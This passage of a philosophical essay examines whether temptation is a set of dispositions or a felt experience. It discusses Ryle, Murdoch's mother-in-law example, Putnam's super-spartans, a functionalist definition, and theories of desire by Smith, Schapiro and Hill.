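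People can also work on their own inclinations. Someone who notices that he gossips too much may develop what Ryle called a second-order inclination, an inclination to weaken or strengthen other inclinations. A smoker is a slave of nicotine if he wants to quit but can never bring himself to take the steps that would break the habit. Ryle added that the motive for such training need not be noble. A hotel-keeper might drill himself in honesty and patience purely to increase his income, and he might do it better than someone with higher ideals. Ryle's strength of will, unlike Campbell's moral effort, is therefore the same whether a person is resisting theft or a World Cup match. Something else has to explain why Ben's struggle was moral, presumably what he was being loyal to.

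Attention is a weak point in this account. Being resolute partly means keeping one's mind on a task, and Ryle tried to explain attention, too, largely by dispositions. He held that driving carefully is driving while ready for emergencies, with no second, inner activity alongside it. The philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place objected to this in 1954 and restated the objection in *Ryle's Behaviorism* (Place 1999), while surveying Ryle's critics. He argued that people often attend to things other than what they are doing, as when they watch or listen. He also argued that attending to a task is different from being ready to do it well, since a skilled ball player who attends to his arm instead of the ball will miss. Place concluded that attending is an inner process, and he went on to argue that it occurs in the brain. If he is right, when Ben's mind kept returning to the box and he kept turning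 his attention back to the key, something was going on in him besides the exercise of readiness to act. This need not have been a feeling, though, so the objection does not establish the phenomenal account.

### How Ben differs from Anna

Films of Ben and Anna turning the key might be indistinguishable. Ryle addressed this kind of case with the example of two men, one frowning on purpose and the other involuntarily, who may look the same in a photograph. He held that the first man does only one thing, rather than one thing on his forehead and another in his mind, and that he differs from the second man in what else is true of him, such as whether he can say straight away what he was trying to do.

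So we should ask what else Ben and Anna do, and what they would have done in other circumstances. If the box had held five thousand pounds, Ben would have stood over it for longer, and Anna would have locked it up and perhaps phoned the bank. If the caretaker had joked about how easy it would be to take the money, Anna would have laughed, and Ben might have laughed too loudly or changed the subject. If they had been drunk, Ben might have taken the money, and Anna would have forgotten to lock the box. On the way home, Ben imagines paying off his overdraft, and Anna wonders what to have for supper. The next week, Ben asks whether someone else could do the counting.

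Some of these differences are private, and Ryle did not deny that private things happen. He wrote of silent soliloquies, daydreams and tunes that run through people's heads, and he held that a pupil who makes a mistake in his head is to blame for the same reasons as one who makes it on paper. In his introduction he insisted that exploding a myth means putting the facts in the right category, not denying them. He objected to treating private events as the real motive and the rest as only its effect. On his account, Ben's daydream about the overdraft displays his liking for money just as his haggling does.

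Ryle is closer to the dispositional account than to the mixed one. He argued that feelings can't be exercises of a motive, because nobody has a pang on purpose, and he thought we learn less about a vain man from his feelings than from his boasting. If no single symptom of a conflict is essential, then felt pangs aren't either. So Ben's double, who glances, hesitates and makes excuses but has no conscious experience, would presumably count as tempted. But Ryle also allowed that having a certain motive includes a tendency to have certain feelings in certain situations, and a defender of the mixed account could build on that.

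### One evening's struggle

Tendencies normally show themselves over time, but Ben's struggle took place on one evening. In *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, Alvarez (2015) argues that Ryle was wrong here, because a person can act from vanity once without being vain. Elizabeth Anscombe had made this criticism in 1957, and Alvarez adds an argument for it. People count as generous only if generosity has moved them often enough, so it must be able to move them before they have the trait. People also act out of character, so Clara may have stolen from greed that evening without being a greedy person.

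Alvarez concludes that motives are not dispositions. Following the philosopher A. R. White, she treats a motive as a kind of explanation that fits an action into a familiar pattern of aims and beliefs. Someone who acts from revenge, for example, wants to harm another person because of an earlier injury and believes that the act will do so. When we say that Clara stole from greed, we say what she was after without claiming anything about what she usually does.

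The criticism succeeds against Ryle's analysis of boasting, which relies on the word "whenever". It is weaker against his account of conflict, because he did not think that every tendency lasts for years. He said that a person who is in a panic for a moment is liable, for that moment, to stiffen or shriek. He also recognised that a statement can both describe what is happening now and predict what to expect. In an example Alvarez quotes, saying that a lump of sugar is dissolving reports more of an event than saying that it is soluble, and predicts more than saying that it is moist. "Ben is struggling not to take the money" could be a statement of this kind. It reports his long pause at the cupboard and also licenses us to expect that he would have weakened if the pause had gone on.

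Ryle also did not have to say that the struggle itself was a tendency. An effort of will is an exercise of tenacity, which happens at a particular time. But if Ben was drawn to the club's money for only twenty minutes in his life, we cannot establish this as Ryle usually would, by induction from how Ben behaves on other occasions. Our only evidence would be the traces left by those twenty minutes.

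### Whether dispositions cause actions

Ryle said that causes are happenings and motives are not, so we do not give a cause when we say that Ben left the money because he is honest. When a polite man passes the salt, hearing his neighbour ask for it causes him to do so at that moment, and his politeness is only his inclination to do that kind of thing. Likewise, the clock striking ten might have caused Ben to lock up when he did. When we call him honest, we say what sort of person he is, and so explain why the clock had that effect on him.

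Ryle called statements about dispositions inference-tickets. Someone who knows that a man speaks French, for example, is entitled to infer that he will understand a French telegram, but the statement that he speaks French does not describe a further process inside him. Ryle treated motives the same way, partly because we find out each other's motives all the time but could never find out that a hidden feeling had caused someone else's action. This argument shows that we don't learn of motives by detecting hidden feelings. But a motive could still be an inner cause that we infer from behaviour, as we can infer that a flat battery is the cause when a car fails to start in a certain way.

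Peter Geach, one of the critics whom Place surveys, compared Ryle's explanation with a joke in Molière, where a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". Place replies that the doctor's answer is empty only as an account of why opium in general has this effect. If we want to know why one patient fell asleep after dinner, it is informative to hear that there was opium in the soup and that opium puts people to sleep. In the same way, "because he is honest" tells us that fear of the caretaker was not Ben's reason for leaving the money, though it doesn't tell us what makes him honest. Geach also remarked that a physicist would lose patience with anyone who told him not to look for an actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron. Place accepts that such differences need a scientific explanation, but thinks that Ryle was only discussing what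 statements about dispositions mean.

Place agrees with the critics that a disposition can be a cause, and thinks Ryle wrongly assumed that only events can be. If the glass had been less brittle, the stone would not have broken it, which is a good reason to count the brittleness as a cause. By the same test, Ben's honesty is a cause, since without it he would have taken the money. David Armstrong went further in 1968 and identified mental dispositions with brain states. Place instead thinks the underlying structure produces the disposition, as the build of an engine produces its horsepower.

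Ryle's disagreement with Donald Davidson, who in 1963 made the best-known case for treating reasons as causes, may be smaller than it sounds. Davidson pointed out that we cite causes that are not events, as when we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. Alvarez finds that he and Ryle agree on a good deal. Both think that some event triggers an action, and that citing a motive explains the action in a different way from citing that event. They differ over whether a disposition is a real state that helps bring the action about, as Davidson thought, or whether there is no such state, only the truth about what the person would do, as Ryle thought.

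Whether dispositions are causes matters more for temptation than for boasting, because temptation involves a conflict. If ascribing a disposition to Ben only gives us an inference ticket, then one ticket entitles us to expect that he will take the money, and another that he will leave it. These expectations conflict, but it is hard to see how that could make Ben's hands shake. Ryle's own comparison of agitation to an eddy seems to require more than tickets, since currents make an eddy because they are water in motion. He warned that talk of "opposing forces" was a hazardous metaphor, but he offered no other explanation of why a person with two conflicting inclinations should be upset. Ben's agitation is not puzzling if his inclinations are real states of him that work in opposite directions. A dispositional account of temptation is therefore more convincing without Ryle's claim that dispositions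 are not causes, and his account of agitation and strength of will does not depend on that claim.

### The masking problem

Philosophers say that the wool around a packed glass masks its fragility. The glass is still fragile, but the wool prevents the fragility from showing. Masking is a problem for the view that having a disposition is just a matter of a certain "if" statement being true. Ryle came close to this view when he said that soluble sugar is sugar that would dissolve in any water at any time.

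C. B. Martin raised a related problem with an imaginary device, the electro-fink, which Place describes. On the simple analysis, to call a wire live is to say that current would flow if a conductor touched it. The electro-fink is attached to a dead wire and makes it live at the instant of contact, so the "if" statement is true of a wire that is not live. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead on contact, so the statement is false of a wire that is live. Alvarez reports that philosophers now generally agree that the simple analysis fails.

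Both problems arise when someone resists temptation. Ben's honesty may stop him from acting on his desire without weakening it, as the wool stops the glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Or sudden shame may end the desire each time he reaches for the box, as the reversed device cuts off the current. Either way, he is inclined to take the money, but it is false that he would take it if he had the chance.

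Place answers Martin by saying that the current will flow if other things are equal, which requires that there be no electro-fink. Similarly, we could say that Ben would take the money if nothing interfered. But what interferes is his own honesty, and if we imagine Ben without his honesty, we should imagine Anna without hers. She might well take fifty pounds too. With this condition, the "if" statement is true of Ben but no longer distinguishes him from Anna.

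Ryle's better answer is that motives, unlike brittleness, show themselves in indefinitely many ways, so something that suppresses one sign of a motive rarely suppresses them all. Alvarez quotes his remark that Jane Austen had to portray her heroine's pride in a thousand different situations, because no single type of action would do. Ben's honesty stops him from taking the money, but it doesn't stop the glances, the excuses or the daydream about his overdraft.

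Alvarez distinguishes between being stopped by others from acting on an inclination and stopping oneself. Someone who is always inclined to run from danger, but whose companions never let him, is a coward. Someone with the same inclination who restrains herself is not a coward, although she has a tendency towards cowardice. Alvarez compares her to Aristotle's continent person. Ben is like her with regard to dishonesty, so the distinction explains why we don't call him a thief at heart. But Alvarez says that the coward held back by his companions regularly *feels* the inclination to run. A defender of the phenomenal account would ask what is left of an inclination that never leads to action if we remove the feeling.

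Suppose Ben is extremely disciplined. He does not glance at the box or fumble with the key, and he cuts off every excuse and daydream as it starts, but he still feels the pull. Ryle could say that Ben's discipline would slip if he were exhausted or drunk, and that this makes him different from Anna even tonight. If it would not slip under any conditions, only the feeling distinguishes him from Anna, and Ryle must either say that Ben was not tempted or admit that a feeling can be enough for temptation. In 1964, Iris Murdoch objected to this kind of theory with a case in which someone's outward behaviour is faultless throughout.

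How much such cases damage Ryle's account depends on what he was trying to achieve. Place calls him a behaviourist, in the sense that he thought we use psychological words mainly to describe and explain what other people publicly say and do. Ryle expected the label and called it harmless. The philosopher Julia Tanney, in *Rethinking Ryle*, her commentary in the 2009 edition of his book, denies that he was a behaviourist in the usual philosophical sense, because he was not trying to define mental words. Ryle said that "knows French", his own example, is a vague expression, and that we don't withdraw it if the man fails to answer when he is asleep or in a panic. If "tempted" works the same way, a masked temptation is a familiar kind of exception and does not refute his account. Tanney also says that Ryle later thought he had played down episodes such as humming a tune in one's head.

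Her reading makes Ryle's theory harder to refute but less of a rival to the phenomenal account. If he was describing when it is right to say that Ben was tempted, someone could accept the whole description and still hold that saying so is right partly because of how the evening felt to Ben.

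## Murdoch's case of a moral change that nobody sees, 1964

Ryle could count every trace of Ben's struggle, such as his glances at the box and his daydream about the overdraft, as a sign of an inclination. Iris Murdoch's *The Idea of Perfection* (1964) describes a struggle that makes no difference to how a person behaves. Murdoch, a novelist who had taught philosophy at Oxford for fifteen years, thought her colleagues missed most of moral life because they looked for it in actions. Her example is a woman who changes her mind about her daughter-in-law.

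### The inner life as a shadow

Murdoch's main target was the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, because he spelled out what she thought other moral philosophers took for granted. She later dedicated a book to him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*. On her account of his *Thought and Action* (1959), a person is an object moving among other objects, and to act is to make a recognisable change in the world. Whatever is real must be open, at least potentially, to several observers. Unexpressed thoughts are real only as shadows are, because we describe them in terms borrowed from speech and action. Thinking that doesn't aim at a conclusion, in action or in judgement, is only daydreaming.

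Murdoch compared this picture of morality to a visit to a shop. The customer inspects goods that look the same to everybody, then chooses, and only the choice expresses who he is. If Hampshire is right, the only morally important event of Ben's evening was leaving the money where it was. Ryle was less dismissive of private thought than Hampshire, but Murdoch believed that both relied on the same argument about the meaning of mental words, which they and others had developed from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work.

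### The argument from public meaning

The argument is easiest to follow for a word like "red". A man who has an odd mental image when he sees red things, or no image at all, still knows what "red" means if he stops at red traffic lights and picks out the ripe tomatoes. Other people can check whether he does these things, but nobody, including him, can check whether he has the right image. So the image contributes nothing to the word's meaning.

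Philosophers then applied the argument to words such as "decision". A child learns this word from people who say "I have decided" and then act. When she later says "All right, I'll go", nothing may pass through her mind that she could identify as the decision. If something does, but she never goes although nothing stops her, we say that she hadn't really decided. Similarly, people distinguish anger from jealousy by how angry and jealous people typically behave, not by comparing two private sensations. The philosophers concluded that the outward pattern is the whole meaning of these words, and that a private event counts as a decision only if it leads up to a public one.

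Murdoch took this argument to claim both that private inner objects are no use in explaining what words mean and that they do not exist. She thought it sound over a certain range, and she agreed that people can be mistaken about what they think and feel. But she objected that philosophers had shown one thing to be useless and then too hastily assumed that something else did not exist. According to Paese (2018), in *The Human, Love, and the Inner Life*, the useless thing is an object in the mind that only its owner can inspect and about which she cannot be wrong. The thing philosophers wrongly discarded is inner life in the ordinary sense, which includes such things as suddenly remembering an errand. Jamieson (2023), in *Paradox and Discovery*, adds that Murdoch mostly blamed those who applied Wittgenstein's ideas, rather than Wittgenstein himself.

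Murdoch's complaint is fair, because people can use a word in circumstances unlike those in which they learned it. Children learn to read by reading aloud to someone who corrects them. Later they read silently, which is just as real. But we can still find out whether a child has read a story by asking her what happened in it. Murdoch wanted a case in which the private activity would matter even if it never showed in anything the person did.

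### M and D

In Murdoch's example, a woman, M, finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile. She dislikes D's accent and the way she dresses, and feels that her son has married beneath him. But M is a very correct person, who behaves beautifully to D from the start and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch suggested imagining that the young couple have emigrated, or that D is dead, to make sure that everything in the story happens in M's mind.

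M could keep this opinion for the rest of her life. Instead she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, that she may be prejudiced and snobbish, and that she is certainly jealous, and she resolves to look again. She thinks carefully about D, who over time comes to seem refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful to her, rather than vulgar, undignified and tiresomely juvenile. M's behaviour was faultless before and has not changed.

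Murdoch admitted that a real case could be hard to judge. M might just not want to think that her son had made a mistake, and some people would say that she was deluding herself. Murdoch asked her readers to imagine that M's motive was justice or love. Mole (2006), in *Attention, Self and The Sovereignty of Good*, notes that M's kinder opinion must also be the more accurate one, since some daughters-in-law really are noisy and tiresome. If D had been like that, an honest look would have left M's opinion much as it was but would have been just as valuable.

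Murdoch's argument from the example can be put in four steps:

1. M's outward conduct is the same throughout.
2. In the meantime she has done something morally good, which was worth doing for its own sake.
3. If people were morally active only in their outward conduct, M would have done nothing of the kind.
4. So some moral activity is not outward conduct.

Hampshire would attack the second step by asking what M did. Presumably she imagined talking to D, dwelt on memories, and tried out descriptions of her. But the same words and pictures could drift through the mind of someone who was not seriously thinking. Hampshire distinguished thinking from drifting by the conclusion that thinking leads to, and in M's case nothing public follows.

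Murdoch replied that there is nothing obscure about what M is doing. Novels are full of such struggles, and anyone could describe one. It looks obscure only to someone who expects M to be watching and reporting a series of distinct inner events. But M is trying to be just to D, and she can do this well or badly, or give up too soon. This also distinguishes her from a woman who idly repeats "D is so spontaneous" to cheer herself up, without caring whether it is true.

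Paese observes that M's old and new words fit the same facts. If D laughs loudly at dinner, the ordinary rules of English allow M to call her either tiresomely juvenile or delightfully youthful. Murdoch thought people go on learning such words throughout their lives, so someone's idea of courage at forty is different from her idea of it at twenty. The argument from public meaning explains how M came to have the words "vulgar" and "simple", but not how she should decide which of them is fair to D.

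### What M would now say and do

A follower of Ryle can accept the story and say that M's change was a change in her dispositions. Murdoch considered a simple version of this reply, in which M's view of D has changed if M would now describe her differently when speaking her mind. Ryle's own theory allows for many more dispositions than this. In an example that Jamieson recounts, someone who believes that the ice is thin warns other people, keeps away from the middle of the pond, and shudders when he imagines someone skating there. Similarly, M would now choose a different photograph of D for the mantelpiece, defend her if a friend made fun of her accent, and remember the wedding differently. M would keep these tendencies even if D died, though she would have far fewer occasions to show them.

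One of Murdoch's two answers was that M might be ready to say different things about D even if nothing had happened in her mind in the meantime. This could come about in the way that an electro-fink makes a dead wire live, a possibility that David Lewis describes in general terms in *Finkish Dispositions*. Suppose M has not thought about D for three years, but a friend's question would shame her into thinking again on the spot. M would speak kindly of D if the friend asked, but she has not changed her mind yet. Like the electro-fink, this case counts only against the simple "if" analysis. A theorist who regards dispositions as real states can say that M has not yet acquired the new disposition.

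Murdoch's better answer was that M has been active in the meantime. Another mother-in-law, N, might start with the same low opinion of her own son's wife, have a small stroke one night, and wake up with opinions like M's new ones. N would now choose the kinder photograph and defend her daughter-in-law too. Her dispositions would have changed in the same way, but she would have done nothing to change them, and nobody would praise her for it. M would deserve some praise, though, even if she had died halfway through revising her opinion of D. So the good thing M did was not simply to end up with better dispositions.

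This answer refutes the view that M's moral change was only a change in what she would do. It does not refute every dispositional account, because such accounts include the exercise of dispositions, and M's months of reflection could be exercises of fairness and self-criticism. Murdoch complained that her opponents left curiously little room for the idea of struggle. That is true of Hampshire's example of the shopper but less true of Ryle, who gives an account of agitation. The dispositional theorist does have to give up the idea that private exercises of a disposition matter only if they affect conduct.

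She also has to say what makes M's thoughts an exercise of fairness and not just thoughts about D. M might be fair to D without being fair-minded in general, just as someone can boast from vanity once without being vain. So she can't rely on the natural answer, that M tends to be fair to other people too.

### Attention before choice

Murdoch called what M does "attention", a word she borrowed from the French philosopher Simone Weil. It meant looking at a particular person or thing justly and lovingly. James had also appealed to attention, but mainly at the moment of temptation. Murdoch thought it mattered mostly before then, because people can choose only among the possibilities they see, and what they see depends on how they have been looking at things for years. They have therefore done most of the choosing before they face an important choice.

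Anna might be an example. Perhaps she has got to know the club's members and knows which of them have to save up for their subscriptions. When she looks at the cash box she sees their money, and it doesn't occur to her that there is anything to decide. Murdoch held that someone who attended properly would have no choices left to make, and that people should aim for this condition, although she thought nobody fully reaches it. Her ideal is therefore closer to Aristotle's virtuous person than to James's heroes of effort.

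She also explained an experience that Campbell would have cited as evidence of freedom. In a hard choice, people sometimes feel that nothing determines what they will do, not even their reasons. Murdoch thought this feeling impresses us only because we forget the attention that came before the choice. She described the anguish that can go with it as a kind of fright, which people feel when they notice how strong their own character is and how little they can control it at that moment. She concluded that people are still free, and that they exercise their freedom in small efforts all the time. Campbell could reply that Ben has not attended perfectly, so he still has to decide what to do about the money tonight. Murdoch left some room for this, since she allowed that people may sometimes act by rule before they see the situation clearly, and that a better understanding may follow.

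The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways attention can fail. M might never notice that her view of D needs another look. She might try to think about D but find her mind going back to her own grievances. Or she might keep her mind on D but still see her through jealousy. The entry also criticises Murdoch for overrating deliberate attention as a source of character. M's snobbery is partly a product of her society, and people usually absorb such attitudes without choosing them. How hard M has to struggle therefore depends partly on where she grew up.

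### Mole's objection

Mole argues that the story of M and D proves less than Murdoch wanted. She believed that states of mind, apart from their effects, often matter a great deal to whether a person is acting well or badly. But the story works only because action is out of the question. If M's thoughts are the only thing that can be good or bad, we naturally judge her by them. Those thoughts might still count for very little if there were something she could do. Suppose that D, widowed and short of money, asked to live with her. Most people would care much more about whether M took her in than about which adjectives M used for her in private.

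Mole agrees with Murdoch's conclusion and offers another argument for it. People should do what a virtuous person would do in their circumstances. But if we describe an act purely as behaviour, we usually can't tell whether a virtuous person would do it. A virtuous person might have to lie or hurt someone, but would not do so callously or brutally, and calling an act callous partly describes the state of mind behind it. States of mind therefore matter even when action is possible, because the descriptions we use to judge actions refer to them.

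M's good manners fit this argument well if we imagine that D lives nearby throughout. At first M's politeness at Sunday lunch hides her contempt, but after she changes her mind it is sincere. A lunch before the change and one after might look the same on film, but we would judge M's conduct at them differently.

Paese denies that Murdoch was interested only in rare episodes that lead to no action. On her reading, Murdoch thought that we cannot understand any human choice without understanding what came before it. If so, M's attention would matter a great deal when D asked for a room, since without it M might see only an imposition. This is a good answer to the suspicion that attention is a private luxury, but it doesn't fully answer Mole, because on this view attention matters for what it leads to. Murdoch needs Mole's argument, or one like it, to show that M's state of mind matters apart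 from its effects when M also has something to do.

### What M is tempted to do

Murdoch mentioned M's temptation only briefly, saying that M is engaged in an internal struggle and may be tempted to enjoy caricatures of D in her imagination. Suppose M starts to imitate D's accent in her head for pleasure, then stops because she thinks it unfair. She is drawn towards an act she judges wrong, so she is tempted, provided that a person can perform an act in her head, as Ryle allowed.

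Ben also had to contend with excuses and daydreams, but he was tempted to steal. In M's case, both the tempting act and her resistance to it take place in thought. There may also be no single moment when she wins. Telling herself not to sneer may not help much, because it keeps her mind on the sneering. It might help more to remember how D sat up with her husband when he was ill, or how nervous D was at their first meeting. M's attention differs from the effort in James's formula because the caricatures become less attractive to her as she comes to see D more justly.

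At first, however, M thought D vulgar and saw nothing wrong with thinking so. She may have enjoyed a caricature of D every week, but nothing in her opposed it, so she was prejudiced rather than tempted. Her temptation began when she suspected herself of snobbery and jealousy. A person can therefore begin to struggle with a temptation because she has become more honest, and not because her desires have grown stronger.

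M might also be tempted to think too well of D, because it would comfort her to believe that her son had chosen wisely. Giving in to this temptation might feel to her exactly like being fair. Mole argues that introspection cannot tell people whether they stand in the right relation to the world, and whether M does depends partly on what D is like. So even if M felt great effort and then warmth towards D, these feelings would not prove that she had seen D justly.

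### Private thought and felt experience

Murdoch's argument requires only that M's activity be private, meaning that M thinks about D and nobody else observes her doing so. M's struggle can be inner in this sense without consisting in felt experience. Privacy differs from phenomenal consciousness, which concerns whether there is something it is like for M to have these thoughts. Someone's toothache is a felt experience even when it is obvious to everyone in the room, and a person can silently work out that she has left her keys at the office without noticing any feeling that goes with the thought. Murdoch chose to describe M's change as the replacement of one set of words by another, remarked that she could have described M's mental images instead, and did not base her argument on how the change felt.

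Paese finds two kinds of privacy in Murdoch's essay, and neither depends on feeling. A thought may be private just because the person does not express it, as when someone intends to type a full stop and then doesn't. M's use of "simple" is private in a second way, because it draws on her own history and other people might not fully understand it even if she tried to explain. Mole goes further and denies that acting from a particular character trait has any distinctive feel. He says that to find out whether an act is loving, we should ask whether it does the other person any good and whether a proper recognition of her good motivated it, rather than whether a special twinge accompanied it.

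A defender of the phenomenal account could find some support in the example. Murdoch stipulated that something has happened that M could introspect, and Paese, following the philosopher John McDowell, holds that M's change of mind does not exist independently of her awareness of it. But being aware of what one thinks is perhaps not the same as feeling something.

We can test this with a double of M who, like Ben's double, has no conscious experience. The double goes through the same sentences, recalls the same dinners, and stops calling D vulgar after the same number of weeks. Her thinking is as private as M's, so if only M resisted a temptation, privacy cannot be the reason. The reason might be that the double cannot love anyone, but since Murdoch wrote that love is knowledge of the individual, anyone who argues this would have to show that such knowledge requires feeling.

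## Inner causes and felt desires, since the 1960s

In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a whole people who hide their pain as well as M's good manners hid her opinion of D. He used them to argue that mental states cause behaviour and are not patterns in it. If he was right, a dispositional account of temptation has to describe what happens inside the tempted person. Philosophers still disagree about whether it also has to mention what that person feels.

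### Super-Spartans and secret temptation

Putnam argued against logical behaviourism, the view that statements about the mind are really statements about what people do or would do. He compared it to mistaking a disease for its symptoms. Even when doctors knew polio only by its symptoms, "polio" meant the disease that normally causes them. That is why doctors who had found the virus could say that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. In the same way, he argued, pain is the normal cause of wincing and groaning, so it is not made up of them.

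So there could be pain without any wincing. Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" whose adults have trained themselves for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They will mention in a pleasant voice that they are in agony, and they admit that this takes a great effort of will. After millions of years, their children are born already sharing the code, so that not even the babies cry. Putnam then imagines "super-super-spartans", who pretend not to know what pain is. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but nothing he says or does distinguishes him from a man who is comfortable.

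This last man is already a case of temptation, since he is drawn towards screaming, which he has resolved never to do, and he holds out. The example is easily adapted to a treasurer. Suppose that Ben comes from a long line of treasurers who think it shameful even to glance at a cash box. He wants the money badly, but he locks up as briskly as Anna does and tells his friend that the evening was dull.

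Putnam argued, against a possible behaviourist objection, that we could find this out by looking at the brain. He imagined scientists who discover waves coming from human brains, learn to decode them into English, and confirm that they match people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned the waves of a super-super-spartan into complaints about pain, it would be unreasonable to insist that he felt none. Further evidence could overturn this conclusion, but the reasoning is ordinary scientific inference, like that of astronomers who infer from lines in the sun's spectrum that it contains cadmium.

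Ryle could accept more of this than a strict behaviourist could, because he counted silent soliloquies among the signs of a motive. The super-Spartans show that an inclination may have no outward signs, because what it leads to depends on everything else the person believes and wants. But they don't show that someone could be tempted with no inclination at all, because temptation is more closely tied to action than pain is. A person might be in pain without being inclined to do anything in particular, but being tempted to take money is, at least in part, being inclined to take it.

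### A functional definition of temptation

Putnam sketched his alternative to behaviourism, which became known as functionalism, in a footnote. Its central idea is the functional state, an internal state defined by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury and heat tend to produce, and that tends to produce groaning, disrupted thought and avoidance. Putnam remarked that if we know only that a creature prefers one thing to another, we don't know whether its chemistry is based on carbon or silicon. Nor can we predict its behaviour without knowing its other preferences and beliefs.

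A functionalist can define temptation in the same way. A person is tempted to do an act, A, if she is in two states, D and J, with the following roles:

1. Trigger: seeing or thinking of a chance to do A sets D going, given her needs and habits.
2. Attention: D tends to bring A back to mind, to make its attractions vivid, and to produce excuses for doing it.
3. Action: D tends to make her do A if she believes she can.
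4. Competition: J is a judgement that A is wrong or a resolution not to do it. It tends to prevent her from doing A, while D tends to weaken J.
5. Outcome: she gives in if D leads her to do A, either in spite of J or by wearing J down first. She resists if J stops D from leading to A, directly or through something else it makes her do, such as looking away.

This is still a dispositional account in a broad sense, since it mentions only what certain states tend to do. But it treats those states as real and as active at a particular time, which solves some of Ryle's problems. Anna might steal if her children were starving, but no state in her plays the role of D this evening. In Ben, D is active even while J restrains it. The fifth clause also explains why Ben would not have overcome his temptation if he had strained against it for ten minutes and then locked the box only because the caretaker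 walked in, since the caretaker, rather than J, would have stopped D.

The definition is unfinished by functionalist standards because it uses words such as "judgement" and "mind". Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, quotes Sydney Shoemaker's requirement that a functional definition, in the strong sense, contain no mental words at all. This requirement is hard to meet for one state at a time, because what a person does depends on several states together. A man who believes that his aunt is about to arrive at the station will go there only if he wants to meet her and knows the way. Functionalists therefore hope to define all of a person's mental states together, by their relations to one another and to physical causes and movements. Nobody has done this for a human mind. Still, none of the five clauses mentions a feeling, and this is what is distinctive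 about the approach.

### Desire without feeling

D is a kind of desire, and one influential theory of desire also leaves out feeling. Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, defended it in 1987 and again in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He distinguished desires from beliefs by what happens when the world does not match them. If Ben believes the box is empty and then sees notes in it, the belief tends to disappear. If he wants the notes to be in his pocket and sees them in the box, the desire tends to survive and disposes him to move them. For Smith, to desire something is to have a set of dispositions of this sort.

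Smith gave examples of desires that people have without feeling them. A parent wants his children to do well, and may feel this desire now and then when he thinks about how vulnerable they are, but he does not stop wanting it in between. Another man goes out of his way every morning to buy his newspaper at a stand with mirrors behind the counter, although the same paper is sold along his direct route. He goes there because he wants to look at himself, though he would sincerely deny it.

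The example of the parent shows little about Ben, because the parent's desire is a standing one and a temptation has to be active at the time. The newspaper buyer is a better example, because his desire affects where he walks this morning. Smith also allowed that a desire can include a disposition to have certain feelings in certain conditions, so his theory doesn't rule out feelings.

The theory has a different problem with temptation. It counts every motive as a desire, including Ben's wish to deserve the club's trust. Ben then has two opposing sets of dispositions, and the theory doesn't explain why one is the temptation and the other the resistance, or why giving in, unlike resisting, isn't usually a struggle.

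### The pull of an inclination

Tamar Schapiro's *Feeling Like It* (2021) is about the kind of desire that makes this difference. She calls it an inclination, a feeling that motivates someone to act while leaving her free not to. Bruxvoort, who discusses the book at length, accepts its three requirements for a theory of inclination. A person cannot become inclined to do something simply by deciding to. An inclination has to come to her as something like a directive about what to do. Other things being equal, going along with it has to be easier than not doing so.

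Some simple theories fail the third requirement. T. M. Scanlon proposed that to have a desire is to have one's attention drawn insistently to considerations in favour of something, which would reduce D to its effect on attention. Bruxvoort objects that a sports fan gripped by the last seconds of a race may fail to notice smoke from the kitchen, but she is distracted, not tempted. Richard Holton similarly objected that a guilty man may keep thinking about the merits of the virtuous course he abandoned and still not want to take it.

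Schapiro's own explanation divides the mind into two parts. The instinctive part, which she calls the inner animal, sees a chocolate cake as something to be eaten and has already started to go for it. The deciding part sees only a cake, and has to work out whether it is worth eating. She says the pressure on the deciding part comes from the burden of having to decide for oneself, not from the inner animal. An inclination offers a chance to escape that burden by letting instinct take over.

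Bruxvoort finds this hard to reconcile with experience. Someone who has drawn up a half-marathon training plan can predict that she will find it hard to stick to. She has already made her decision, so it is unclear what burden of deciding remains. The difficulty she expects is that she will want to stay on the sofa. It is also unclear why freedom, if it is the burden, would weigh on her only when she is inclined to do something else.

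Bruxvoort concludes that the inclination itself exerts the pressure. She describes an inclination as a provisional decision of the instinctive mind, which would settle what we did if we were only creatures of instinct. This explains the asymmetry quite well. If part of Ben has, in effect, already decided to take the money, he can give in just by letting it carry on, but to resist he has to stop it. The pull is also his own rather than an outside force, because the instinctive mind is part of him.

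But it doesn't follow that the pull must be felt. A car with badly aligned wheels is easier to let drift than to keep straight, and the car feels nothing. A functionalist can add to the third clause that D leads to action by default, while J does so only with some further process, such as a deliberate shift of attention. Schapiro does call an inclination a feeling, but her explanation and Bruxvoort's rely on the division between instinct and decision, not on feeling. They give a good reason to add an asymmetry to Smith's theory. A phenomenal theorist would have to argue further that the difficulty of resisting consists in how it feels.

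### Whether temptation needs a desire at all

The accounts discussed so far assume that a tempted person wants something. Hill (2025), in *Resisting Desire*, points out that "tempt" comes from a Latin verb for trying or testing. When a marquis in Chaucer sets out to "tempte" his wife, he is testing her fidelity. Hill therefore defines two kinds of temptation, external and internal, only the second of which requires desire. In external temptation, something outside a person makes her focus on an act that she believes is not the best one available. In internal temptation, she feels a desire to do the act, thinks that she could do it and that it would conflict with her long-term goals, and is torn as a result.

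Suppose a friend urges Anna to borrow fifty pounds from the box. She has to consider the idea to refuse it, but it does not appeal to her. By Hill's definitions, she has faced an external temptation and no internal one. He uses the distinction to interpret the temptations of Christ. In his view, Jesus could be hungry in the desert, and want not to be hungry, without feeling any desire to turn stones into bread. Most analytic theologians who have recently written on the subject disagree with him, and several hold that nobody is tempted without some desire to do the act.

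Anna was "tempted" that evening, but she felt no desire for the money and had no inclination to take it. Her case would therefore count as much against Ryle and the functionalists as against the phenomenal account. It is better to say that her friend tested her, since a test can take place without a struggle, and both kinds of theory are meant to explain the struggle.

Hill's definition of internal temptation does not settle which theory is right either. He notes that philosophers often use "desire" for any inner state or disposition that motivates people, while psychologists tend to use it for a feeling of wanting that occurs at a particular time. He adopts the psychologists' usage, which makes his definition phenomenal. If he had adopted the philosophers' usage and replaced "feels" with "has", it would be dispositional.

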